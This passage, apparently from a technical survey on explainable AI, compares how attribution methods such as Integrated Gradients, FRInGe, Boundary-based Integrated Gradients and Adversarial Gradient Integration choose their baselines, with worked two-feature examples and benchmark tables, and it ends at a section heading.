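For two-class classifiers, *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a baseline that needs no generator and lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class. The baseline should also lie within the data distribution, where training has shaped the boundary, and be as close to the input as these conditions allow.

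In the two-feature model, the boundary point closest to (2, 1) is (2, 0), which gives the attribution (0, 0.5). If x2 is never below 0.3 in the data, the closest boundary point within that range is (0.8, 0.4). The attribution then becomes (0.2, 0.3), so restricting the baseline to the range of the data gives x1 a nonzero attribution.

Morasso and colleagues want a close baseline because a line from a distant boundary point to the input may cross the boundary again and collect gradients from differently oriented pieces of it. A line from the closest boundary point cannot cross it again, since any crossing would itself be closer to the input. This guarantee no longer holds if the closest point lies outside the data and the user has to choose another.

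Their search algorithm starts at the input and repeatedly moves towards a randomly chosen training example from whichever class currently has the lower probability. The further the probability is from 0.5, the larger the step. At a probability of 0.9, for example, the step covers 40% of the distance, unless the user shrinks the steps over time. The search stops when the probability reaches 0.5. Repeated searches find different boundary points, and the user picks the closest. The search uses no gradients, unlike Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which looks for a nearby boundary point with an adversarial attack.

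All tests used synthetic data with two classes. Two datasets had two features, one had three, and the last consisted of simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carried information about the class. In two dimensions, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, which computes the boundary exactly.

There is less evidence that the attributions are better. Morasso and colleagues mainly point out that they are all positive with the recommended baseline, whereas other baselines give mixed signs. For a linear model, this is because the line from the closest boundary point to the input runs parallel to the weight vector w, so each attribution is proportional to w_i² and can't be negative. For example, if the score is x1 − x2 and the boundary is at zero, the input (2, 1) gets the attribution (0.5, 0.5), although raising x2 lowers the score. The positive attribution for x2 is correct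 relative to the baseline (1.5, 1.5), because x2 is higher there than in the input.

But it defeats one of their aims, which was to have a sign that shows whether increasing a feature pushes the input towards a class. Their example is whether a larger hippocampus counts towards a healthy brain or Alzheimer's disease. To keep that information, they recommend examining the average gradient separately, which is (1, −1) in the linear example.

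The first two conditions are also hard to satisfy together, because a good classifier tends to place its boundary in the gap between the classes, where there are few data. In the plots by Morasso and colleagues, the baselines lie between the groups. For photographs, moving from one image towards another produces a blend of the two, which is unlike the training data. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that realistic data and methods other than Integrated Gradients remain to be tested.

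### FRInGe: a neutral prediction instead of a neutral input

When a classifier has many classes, a neutral baseline could be an image for which it favours none of them. *FRInGe* uses as its reference the prediction that gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The user specifies this prediction instead of a baseline image, and the algorithm looks for an image that approximately produces it.

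FRInGe first computes a path between the two predictions. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc between the two points on this sphere, which is the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. For example, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28).

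FRInGe then changes the input in small steps so that the prediction follows this plan. Each step takes into account how strongly changes in the input affect the prediction. For images, FRInGe also smooths the picture and the direction of the step. It multiplies each step by the gradient of the class logit and sums the results to get the attributions. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the difference in the logit between the original image and the image where the search ends.

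With two classes, the neutral prediction corresponds to the decision boundary. In the two-feature model, without the smoothing meant for images, the slope in x1 is zero along the whole path from (2, 1), so the path runs straight down to (2, 0). The attribution is (0, 0.5), so a better-defined reference does not by itself solve saturation.

The experiments covered six ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-18, for example, the results included:

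| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.443 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.488 |
| BlurIG | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.577 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.597 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.095 | 0.601 |

BlurIG integrates along increasingly blurred copies of the image. FRInGe-B is a version of FRInGe that needs less computation because it groups all classes except the target into one. The last column also reflects whether the size of the attributions matches the change in the model's confidence. On that measure, FRInGe had a higher average than all ten rival methods on five of the six classifiers, although on ResNet-18 its uncertainty interval overlaps with BlurIG's.

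BlurIG did best among the rivals on ordinary insertion and deletion, and clearly beat FRInGe on ResNet-18. *FRInGe* suggests that this may be because the tests also remove pixels by blurring. FRInGe may benefit for the same reason, since its smoothing gradually blurs the image. Without smoothing, its results were worse and the images along the path became speckled. FRInGe-B beat the full method on both ordinary measures on five classifiers, which suggests that keeping every class separate adds little to the ranking of pixels.

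The search often stops short of the neutral prediction. The setting that came closest had no limit on the step length, and its final prediction for ResNet-50 was still only about as spread out as an even split over 88 of the 1,000 classes. Limiting the step length makes the sum of gradients more accurate but moves the end point further from neutral. Even with the limit, the attributions missed the difference they should add up to by 42% on average for ResNet-50, but by only 1% for ResNet-18.

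FRInGe is also slow. On an H100 GPU, it took 44 to 319 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. The user still chooses the reference prediction, the step limits and the amount of smoothing. In the experiments, these settings were tuned separately for each classifier, using an objective that included the insertion and deletion scores.

### The case for choosing the baseline by the input alone

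Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, let the user choose any baseline image, with black as the natural default. The attribution explains how the model's output differs from its output for that image. They reject the recommendation of Sundararajan and colleagues that the score at the baseline should be near zero, because of their work with DETR, an object detector that outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. A black image still produces boxes and scores in DETR, and an input that sets all these outputs to zero at once is almost impossible to find.

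Cui and Fan apply this rule inside the network too. They run the baseline image through the first layers and use the resulting features as the baseline for the remaining layers. The earlier methods LayerCAM and ODAM multiply internal features by their gradients in one step. This implies a baseline of all-zero features, but there may be no image that produces them.

Cui and Fan judge methods by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. On 1,194 photographs, ODAM's error for DETR's class probability was 0.98. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.27 when applied to features from an early part of the network, and 0.03 with features closer to the output. It used 256 steps, or 2,000 for the photographs with the largest errors. ODAM took about 3 minutes, while Integrated Gradients took about 169 minutes with the earlier features and 36 with the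 later ones. Cui and Fan concede that, strictly speaking, the comparison with ODAM isn't appropriate, because the baselines differ.

Attribution error amounts to the usual completeness check, which cannot show that one baseline is better than another. Despite the argument for black, a black baseline still gives black pixels no credit when the user wants scores for pixels. Scores for internal features are less affected, since the features at a black spot also depend on its surroundings. Cui and Fan note that the method needs a fixed set of outputs, but some detectors return a different number of boxes for each image.

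### Text and the search for an absent word

For text, the baseline replaces the embeddings of tokens, which are words or parts of words. No embedding is as obvious a baseline as a black image is for images. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the padding token that fills up short inputs, the mask token that stands for a hidden word, and the average embedding. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the token that marks the end of a text. For a related method, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token with whichever token is numbered 0 in the model's vocabulary.

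*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) prefers masks to padding because they bring the model's output at the baseline closer to zero. For sequences of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding, but for a single token the outputs were similar (1.36 and 1.40). A mask baseline suits models that learned to fill in masked words. Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and are normally trained without masks. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), masking words made over 93% of inputs out-of-distribution for instruction-tuned models, but at most 0.5% for models fine-tuned on the task.

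Recent tests on large language models reach different conclusions about how much this matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on them. With a zero baseline, it gave too much weight to the first tokens of a text and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia", because large gradients near the baseline, where the inputs are out-of-distribution, dominated the sum. *GrAInS* (2025), which looks for influential tokens to steer a model's behaviour, found Integrated Gradients more reliable than the gradient or SmoothGrad, both for language models and for models that also process images. These results don't directly contradict each other, since the first is about ranking words in a worked example and the second is about choosing tokens for steering.

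Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, and their mask token is a better-founded baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it because the model is trained to treat it as missing information. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the entire prompt and computes attributions for each round. By completeness, the attributions add up to the effect of replacing the masks with the prompt. A token with a negative score suppresses the output being explained.

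Even then, only the two ends of the path occur in training. A point halfway between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding is usually not the embedding of any token. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore allows paths that bend, so that the points can lie closer to the embeddings of real words. Along such a path, each coordinate may move only from its baseline value towards its value for the word.

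## The nearest adversarial example as the baseline

Morasso and colleagues look for a baseline that lies on the decision boundary and resembles the training data. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta drop the second condition. Their baseline is the nearest adversarial example, the closest input that the network puts in another class, and they find it by attacking the network.

### The boundary's normal vector as an explanation

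Wang and colleagues want an explanation to identify the features that put an input on its side of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, they accept only the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it, as a faithful explanation. Many directions raise the score, but only the normal is the shortest path from the input to the boundary. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the average gradient in Integrated Gradients all point along the normal when the classifier is linear.

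The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces with different normals, so Wang and colleagues choose the piece closest to the input. The gradient at the input is guaranteed to be normal to that piece only if the piece lies in the input's activation region. Otherwise, the gradient may be normal to a hyperplane that isn't part of the network's boundary.

In the two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, the boundary point nearest to the input (2, 1.7) is about (0.52, 0.96). It lies on the left-hand piece of the boundary, x1 + 0.5·x2 = 1, whose normal is (1, 0.5). The shortest way to flip the prediction therefore lowers x1 twice as much as x2. The gradient at the input, however, is (0, 0.5), so a gradient-based explanation attributes nothing to x1.

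### Two attributions built on the boundary

Let c be the predicted class and x′ the nearest adversarial example, so that every input closer to x than x′ still belongs to class c. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient at x′ instead of at x:

BSM_i(x) = ∂f_c(x′)/∂x′_i.

BSM describes only one piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces near an input. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) therefore applies Integrated Gradients with the nearest adversarial example, x′, as the baseline, so the scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′). BIG weights the gradient of each activation region on the line from x′ to x by the fraction of the line inside that region.

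Three inputs to the two-feature model show what the two methods do:

| Input | Nearest boundary point | Gradient | BSM | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (2, 1.6) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.8) |
| (2, 1.7) | (0.52, 0.96) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.48, 0.37) |

At (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is one unit away and differs only in x2, so x1 gets zero attribution. BIG gives a saturated feature nonzero attribution only if the nearest boundary lies beyond the flat region, as in the last row.

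The last two inputs are almost identical and lie on the same linear piece, yet x1 gets no credit for the first and most of the credit for the second. The baseline changes abruptly between them because they are nearest to different parts of the boundary.

The definitions also have a problem when the classifier has a separate score for each class. The boundary between classes c and j is where f_c equals f_j, so its normal is ∇(f_c − f_j), but Wang and colleagues use ∇f_c alone, both in the definitions and in a proof that relies on them. Suppose f_c = x1 + 2·x2 and f_j = 2·x2. The boundary is x1 = 0, so x2 has no influence on the decision, but BSM gives (1, 2) and ranks x2 first. BIG correctly gives x2 zero attribution in this example, because the nearest boundary point differs from the input only in x1 and the factor x2 − x′2 is therefore zero. Using f_c − f_j in both definitions would fix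 the problem.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is as hard as proving that no change below a given size can flip the prediction. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues instead run three attacks and keep the closest adversarial example that any of them finds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed radius of the input. AutoPGD is a variant that adjusts its own step size. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack includes the size of the change in the objective it minimises.

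All the networks in their tests were ResNet50 image classifiers. Some came from adversarial training, which replaces each training image with an adversarial version of it, within a fixed radius, and teaches the network to classify that version correctly. The table shows the average Euclidean distance to the boundary:

| Network | PGD alone | All three attacks | Images with an adversarial example |
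|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training (radius 3.0) | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (radius 0.5) | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

The adversarial example an attack finds gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, adding the other attacks to PGD cut the distance to the nearest known adversarial example by more than two thirds, so PGD alone would have given a baseline much further from the input than the nearest adversarial example.

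The search on the standard ImageNet network found no adversarial example for 28% of the images. For these images, the software uses the last point that PGD reached, which still belongs to the original class. BIG is then ordinary Integrated Gradients from a nearby baseline, and its scores don't support any definite conclusion about a boundary.

The successful searches end very close to the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a distance of 0.548 means that each value typically changes by 0.0014, about a third of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. The explanation therefore covers a neighbourhood of images that all look the same to a person.

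### Do the maps fall on the object?

Wang and colleagues compared the attributions with human-drawn boxes around the objects in 1,500 photographs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet. They used several measures, of which three are easy to interpret:

- Overlap is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive scores, divided by the area that the two cover together.
- Share in box is the fraction of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
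- Positive share is the fraction of the attribution inside the box that is positive.

Higher is better on each. The first three columns of numbers are for the standard ImageNet network and the last three for the network from adversarial training with radius 3.0:

| Method | Overlap | Share in box | Positive share | Overlap | Share in box | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
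| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

BIG ranks first or ties for first in every column except one. BSM scores the same as the plain gradient, which supports the view that a single piece of boundary is not enough.

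BIG leads by the most on positive share, probably for reasons that have little to do with finding the object. While the line stays within one linear piece, no pixel can get a negative score, wherever it lies in the image, as with the boundary baselines of Morasso and colleagues. A map with only positive scores would get a perfect positive share of 1. Wang and colleagues also suspect the choice of baseline explains some of this result.

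Overlap also rewards a map for having more positive scores, even if they are placed at random. If the box covers half of the photograph, a map with positive scores on a random half of its pixels has an overlap of about 0.33, while a map that is positive everywhere has 0.5. Share in box doesn't have this bias. On that measure, BIG beats Integrated Gradients by 0.04 on the standard network but falls just behind SmoothGrad. After adversarial training, its lead over Integrated Gradients grows to 0.09.

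Boxes also test plausibility more than faithfulness. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted part of the leaf that a butterfly was sitting on. The leaf may well have contributed to the classification, but a bounding-box test counts the highlighting as an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the boxes miss relevant objects or include too much background. They still prefer boxes to tests that change the input and measure the score, because they want to know whether the network associates the relevant features with the label.

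### When the ordinary gradient is close enough

Wang and colleagues also ask when the search is unnecessary. They call an attribution method g locally robust at x, with constants λ and δ, if

‖g(x″) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x″ − x‖ for every x″ within a distance δ of x.

The attribution changes at most λ times as fast as the input, a property usually called attribution robustness. It concerns the explanation rather than the prediction, since a network can keep its prediction throughout a neighbourhood while the attribution changes a great deal.

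Their Proposition 1 applies the definition to the gradient. If the gradient is locally robust at x and the nearest boundary point x′ lies within δ, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖,

where n is the normal of the nearest boundary piece. The gradient is thus a good substitute for the normal if it changes slowly or the boundary is close. Since the proof takes n to be the gradient at x′, the result follows directly from the definition and would hold for any other point within δ.

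For a ReLU network the bound can be very loose, because the gradient jumps at the border of an activation region. At (2, 1.7), the smallest possible λ is 1, since the gradient changes by 1 across a border one unit away. At (1.1, 1.7), the border is only 0.1 away, so λ has to be at least 10.

Another theorem shows that, for a one-layer network smoothed with Gaussian noise of width σ, the difference between the gradients at the input and at the boundary has a bound proportional to 1/σ. This suggests using SmoothGrad, which takes less computation, when the search takes too much. On ResNet50 and 500 images, SmoothGrad maps for the original and adversarial images became more similar as σ increased. But the bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for SmoothGrad implies this for any two nearby inputs, so the result isn't specific evidence about boundaries.

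Adversarial training had a much larger effect. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between each ordinary attribution and its boundary version on ImageNet:

| Training | Gradient and BSM | Integrated Gradients and BIG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 per pixel value | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 1.61 | 1.45 |

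The drop from 17.07 to between 0.69 and 1.74 fits the claim that robust networks have smoother boundaries. But the Euclidean distance between two maps also shrinks if both contain smaller numbers. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so smaller gradients may account for part of the drop.

Localisation tended to be somewhat better when attributions agreed more closely with their boundary versions. In the standard network, the closeness of Integrated Gradients to BIG correlated across images with overlap (0.35), share in box (0.30) and, more weakly, positive share (0.20).

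### The warning about adversarial baselines

Four years before BIG, Sundararajan and colleagues warned against this kind of baseline. In their example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope produces a baseline that scores zero for the label "elephant". They want every feature visible in the map to be a property of the input, but attributions computed from such a baseline might contain artefacts of the baseline itself.

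BIG avoids the obvious form of this problem because its baseline is almost identical to the input, so it doesn't introduce differences from another microscope. The problem remains in a less visible form because every BIG score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, the attack's change to that feature. If the attack finds a different adversarial example, the map changes.

For example, suppose a classifier predicts the positive class when min(x1, x2) exceeds 1, and the input is (2, 2). The points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally close to the input and both lie on the boundary. BIG gives attributions of (1, 0) with the first as the baseline and (0, 1) with the second, although the function is symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients gives such features equal attributions if their values are equal in both the input and the baseline. Wang and colleagues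 claim this symmetry for BIG, but an attack doesn't guarantee a baseline with equal values.

Those who use adversarial baselines could reply that the change found by the attack answers their question, since it shows which features would move the input across the boundary. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) defends adversarial baselines along these lines. If a baseline always changes the model's output, attribution amounts to finding the features that change the decision. The paper adds that the network itself defines an adversarial example, which removes the ambiguity of choosing a baseline for each task.

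Wang and colleagues can also point to known faults of the black baseline. Their network labels one photograph of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline credited the white dog's body and gave the black dog a mixture of positive and negative scores, whereas BIG ranked the black dog highest. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog left it unchanged. This supports BIG over a black baseline, though only for this photograph.

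An adversarial baseline leaves some ambiguity, because "nearest" depends on how one measures distance. Suppose someone records x1 in the two-feature model in units twice as large, so that the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 1) and the model is otherwise the same. The nearest boundary point is then (0.59, 0.82) in the old units, and BIG gives attributions of (0.41, 0.09) instead of (0, 0.5). For features such as income and age, which have no common unit, the ranking of the features can depend on a choice of scale that the user may not have noticed. Pixels share a unit, but an attack can limit either the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any one pixel, and these can lead to different baselines.

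### Is adversarial training the better remedy?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their results that, with enough resources to train a robust network, Integrated Gradients would give practically the same explanations as BIG with much less computation. Those explanations would describe the new network, so this doesn't help someone who needs to explain one already in use. The approach also depends on whether adversarial training reliably improves attributions, and the evidence from later work is mixed.

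Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, measured how much attribution maps change after a small perturbation to the image. The usual measure is the share of top-ranked pixels that stay top-ranked. Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict because it counts a shift of one or two pixels as a complete failure, which can make even random noise look like a strong attack. Their own measure also counts a top-ranked pixel as a match if it lies within a 7 × 7 window around a top-ranked pixel in the other map.

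On smaller datasets, such as handwritten digits and photographs of flowers, adversarial training made Integrated Gradients more stable on both measures. They conclude that the advantage disappears on larger datasets. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, with random changes to the pixels, the results were:

| Method | Strict overlap, standard training | Strict overlap, adversarial training | Tolerant overlap, standard training | Tolerant overlap, adversarial training |
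|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The conclusion holds for the gradient, which becomes less stable on both measures. Integrated Gradients becomes less stable on the strict measure but slightly more stable on the tolerant one, and DeepLIFT becomes much more stable. Whether adversarial training helps on ImageNet therefore depends on the attribution method and on how strictly one compares the maps.

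A map may also change because the network, rather than the attribution method, is sensitive to the input. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that most measures mix up the robustness of the method with that of the network. If a tiny change to an image makes the network respond very differently, a faithful map ought to change as well. They therefore compare attributions only between inputs that are close to each other, have the same predicted class and have similar logits for that class. They produce these inputs with a generative adversarial network trained separately for each image.

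They tested eight methods on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a poorly trained network for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, an older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one, while the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the results don't show whether the benefits of adversarial training would hold under the new measure.

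SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by the new measure but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity here means the correlation between the total attribution of a set of features and the drop in output when those features are set to their baseline values. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable. The fidelity test may be unfair to SmoothGrad, which computes slopes rather than contributions relative to a baseline.

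Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and more stable when noise was added to the input. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits; lower is better. For the gradient on Fashion-MNIST, this score rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of the increase may be because a robust network's logits change less, so the same change in the map gives a higher score.

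As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues blur the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training. After an early layer they add a block that applies a Gaussian filter to each feature map A, mixes the results with a learned 1 × 1 convolution and adds them back to the original:

A + Conv(Gaussian(A)).

This brought the value on Fashion-MNIST down to 11.77. In the main results, blurring improved relative output stability on all three datasets, for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but never fully restored it to the level seen with standard training.

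The cost in accuracy was high. The table shows the percentage of unaltered test images that each network classified correctly:

| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |

Adversarial training improved Integrated Gradients' score on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but did not improve it on Fashion-MNIST. Bhusal and colleagues note that they tested only convolutional networks and mid-sized datasets, and that adversarial training may have different effects at larger scale.

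They also showed gradient maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the map. The ratings averaged 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The networks whose classifications the students trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

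## Adding up gradients along an attack

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses an attack only to find a baseline, then integrates along a straight line. Other methods add up gradients at points along the attack's own path, so a single attack supplies both the baseline and the path. Pan, Li and Zhu introduced an early method of this kind, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (2021). They question why a user should prefer a black image or white noise as the baseline when both lack any signal. An adversarial example seems less arbitrary to them because it is derived from the network and the input.

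AGI finds what separates the predicted class t from each false class and adds up the results, rather than directly explaining why the network predicted t.

### How AGI works

For an image with the predicted class t, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a false class r at random.
2. At the current image, compute the gradients of two probabilities, P_r for the false class and P_t for the predicted one.
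3. Work out a step that moves every feature by ε, up or down, whichever raises P_r. A feature with a zero gradient stays where it is.
4. Multiply each feature's move by its gradient of P_t and subtract the product from the feature's score. A move that lowers P_t therefore raises the score.
5. Take the step and go back to 2, until the network predicts r or the attack reaches its step limit.
6. Do the same for other false classes and add up all the scores.

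For one false class, the score of feature i is

−Σ_k d_i^(k) · ∂P_t(x^(k))/∂x_i, with d_i^(k) = ε · sign(∂P_r(x^(k))/∂x_i),

where x^(k) is the image after k steps. With small steps, the scores add up to roughly P_t at the input minus P_t at the end of the attack. So AGI does have a baseline in the sense of completeness, namely the image where the attack stops.

With two classes, P_r is 1 − P_t, so the two gradients are opposites and every term in the sum equals ε·|∂P_t/∂x_i|. AGI then adds up absolute gradients and can't give any feature a negative score. With more classes, negative scores are possible, because changing a feature can raise both P_r and P_t while lowering the probability of a third class.

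In the two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, the attack has to lower f to 1. At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.5), so each step of 0.05 lowers x2 and leaves x1 unchanged. After 20 steps the attack reaches (2, 0) and the class flips. With f in place of the probability, the attribution is (0, 0.5). x1 gets zero attribution because the attack never moves it out of the flat region.

For the input (2, 1.7), the nearest boundary point is (0.52, 0.96), and with that baseline BIG gives x1 more credit than x2. AGI again moves only x2. With a limit of 20 steps, it stops at (2, 0.7), where the prediction is still positive, and returns (0, 0.5). Without the limit, it would take 34 steps and return (0, 0.85). A gradient attack that searched for BIG's baseline from the same input would also move only x2, so it would miss the nearest point.

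Pan and colleagues set ε to 0.05, the limit to 20 steps and the number of false classes to 20 of ImageNet's 999. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step changes each colour value by up to 0.05, which can move a 224 × 224 photograph a Euclidean distance of about 19. The attacks of Wang and colleagues found adversarial examples for a standard ResNet50 at an average distance of 0.55. Reaching one particular class takes a larger change than reaching the nearest one, but Pan and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest image that the network puts in the target class, and their algorithm does not search for the closest image.

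Large steps also affect the sum. AGI uses the gradient at the start of each step, not the end, so if the class flips after one step, the attribution contains only the gradient at the input. Saturation then hides features as it does in a saliency map.

### Is the route straight in feature space?

Pan and colleagues justify the curved route by arguing that the shortest line between the network's internal features matters more than the shortest line between two images, which Integrated Gradients takes. Let φ(x) be the features in the second-to-last layer. The last layer is linear, so the logit of class r is w·φ(x) for some weight vector w. The logit's gradient with respect to φ is w everywhere, so steepest ascent follows a straight line in feature space. By the chain rule, they say, backpropagation then yields the matching curve in the input space.

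A short check, which is not in their paper, shows that this last step fails in general. An attack can only move the input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to x, the gradient at the input is Jᵀw, and a small step η·Jᵀw moves the features by about

η·JJᵀw.

This is parallel to w only if w is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. That holds if JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, for example, but nothing guarantees that w is an eigenvector at every point of the route in a trained network.

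Suppose the features are φ1 = x1 and φ2 = x2 + max(x2 − 1, 0), with w = (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the features first move in the direction (1, 1). Once x2 passes 1, J changes, the input gradient becomes (1, 2) and the features move in the direction (1, 4), so the path bends in feature space. The path also bends with signed steps, which AGI uses because they get past local maxima more easily. In that case, the features' direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2).

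The argument also assumes that the attack climbs the logit, while another part of the derivation relies on the probabilities summing to 1. With three or more classes, the gradient of a probability with respect to φ changes direction as the probabilities change. Pan and colleagues remark that the last layer needn't be linear, because steepest ascent works regardless. Steepest ascent may well still reach the other class, but there is no longer a reason to call its route the shortest.

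They support their choice of route by comparing heatmaps. When they replaced the curve with a straight line from the same adversarial examples, the high scores were scattered more thinly over the image. The route clearly affects the heatmap, but this could happen whether or not the curve is straight in feature space.

### From separate comparisons to one explanation

Since the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero, so at any point

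∇P_t = −Σ ∇P_r, with the sum over the false classes r.

Inspired by this, Pan and colleagues make the broader claim that the AGI scores summed over all false classes are equivalent to Integrated Gradients, up to a minus sign. They state this as an assumption and don't prove it. The equation holds at a single point, but the attacks on different classes separate after the first step and collect gradients at different images. The claim also doesn't specify which baseline Integrated Gradients should use. In the two-feature model, AGI's (0, 0.5) matches Integrated Gradients from the baseline (2, 0), but from (0, 0) Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.5). It is also unclear where the minus sign comes from, because both methods measure how much the predicted class gains on the way to the input.

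Without the assumption, AGI is still a sum of comparisons, each with its own end point, much as Expected Gradients averages over many baselines. A single comparison can also be informative. In one photograph of a koala in a tree, AGI highlighted only the animal when the false class was toilet tissue, but also part of the trunk when the false class was polecat. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps distinguish the koala from a polecat because polecats don't live in trees.

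The number of false classes matters a great deal to the test scores. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a black baseline for Integrated Gradients:

| Method | Insertion, Inception V3 | Deletion, Inception V3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
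| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |
| Gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |

Adding classes improves AGI's insertion score but worsens its deletion score. On Inception V3, AGI with 10 classes scores worse than the plain gradient on both measures, and it needs 20 to score better on insertion. Pan and colleagues argue that a small sample of classes is enough because many comparisons share evidence; whatever separates a Labrador from a cat, for example, also helps separate a shepherd dog from a cat. The insertion gain per added class does shrink on Inception V3, from about 0.014 over the first ten classes to 0.003 over the next ten. Because the algorithm draws the classes at random, two runs on the same image can still give different maps.

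### MFABA: the trapezoid rule

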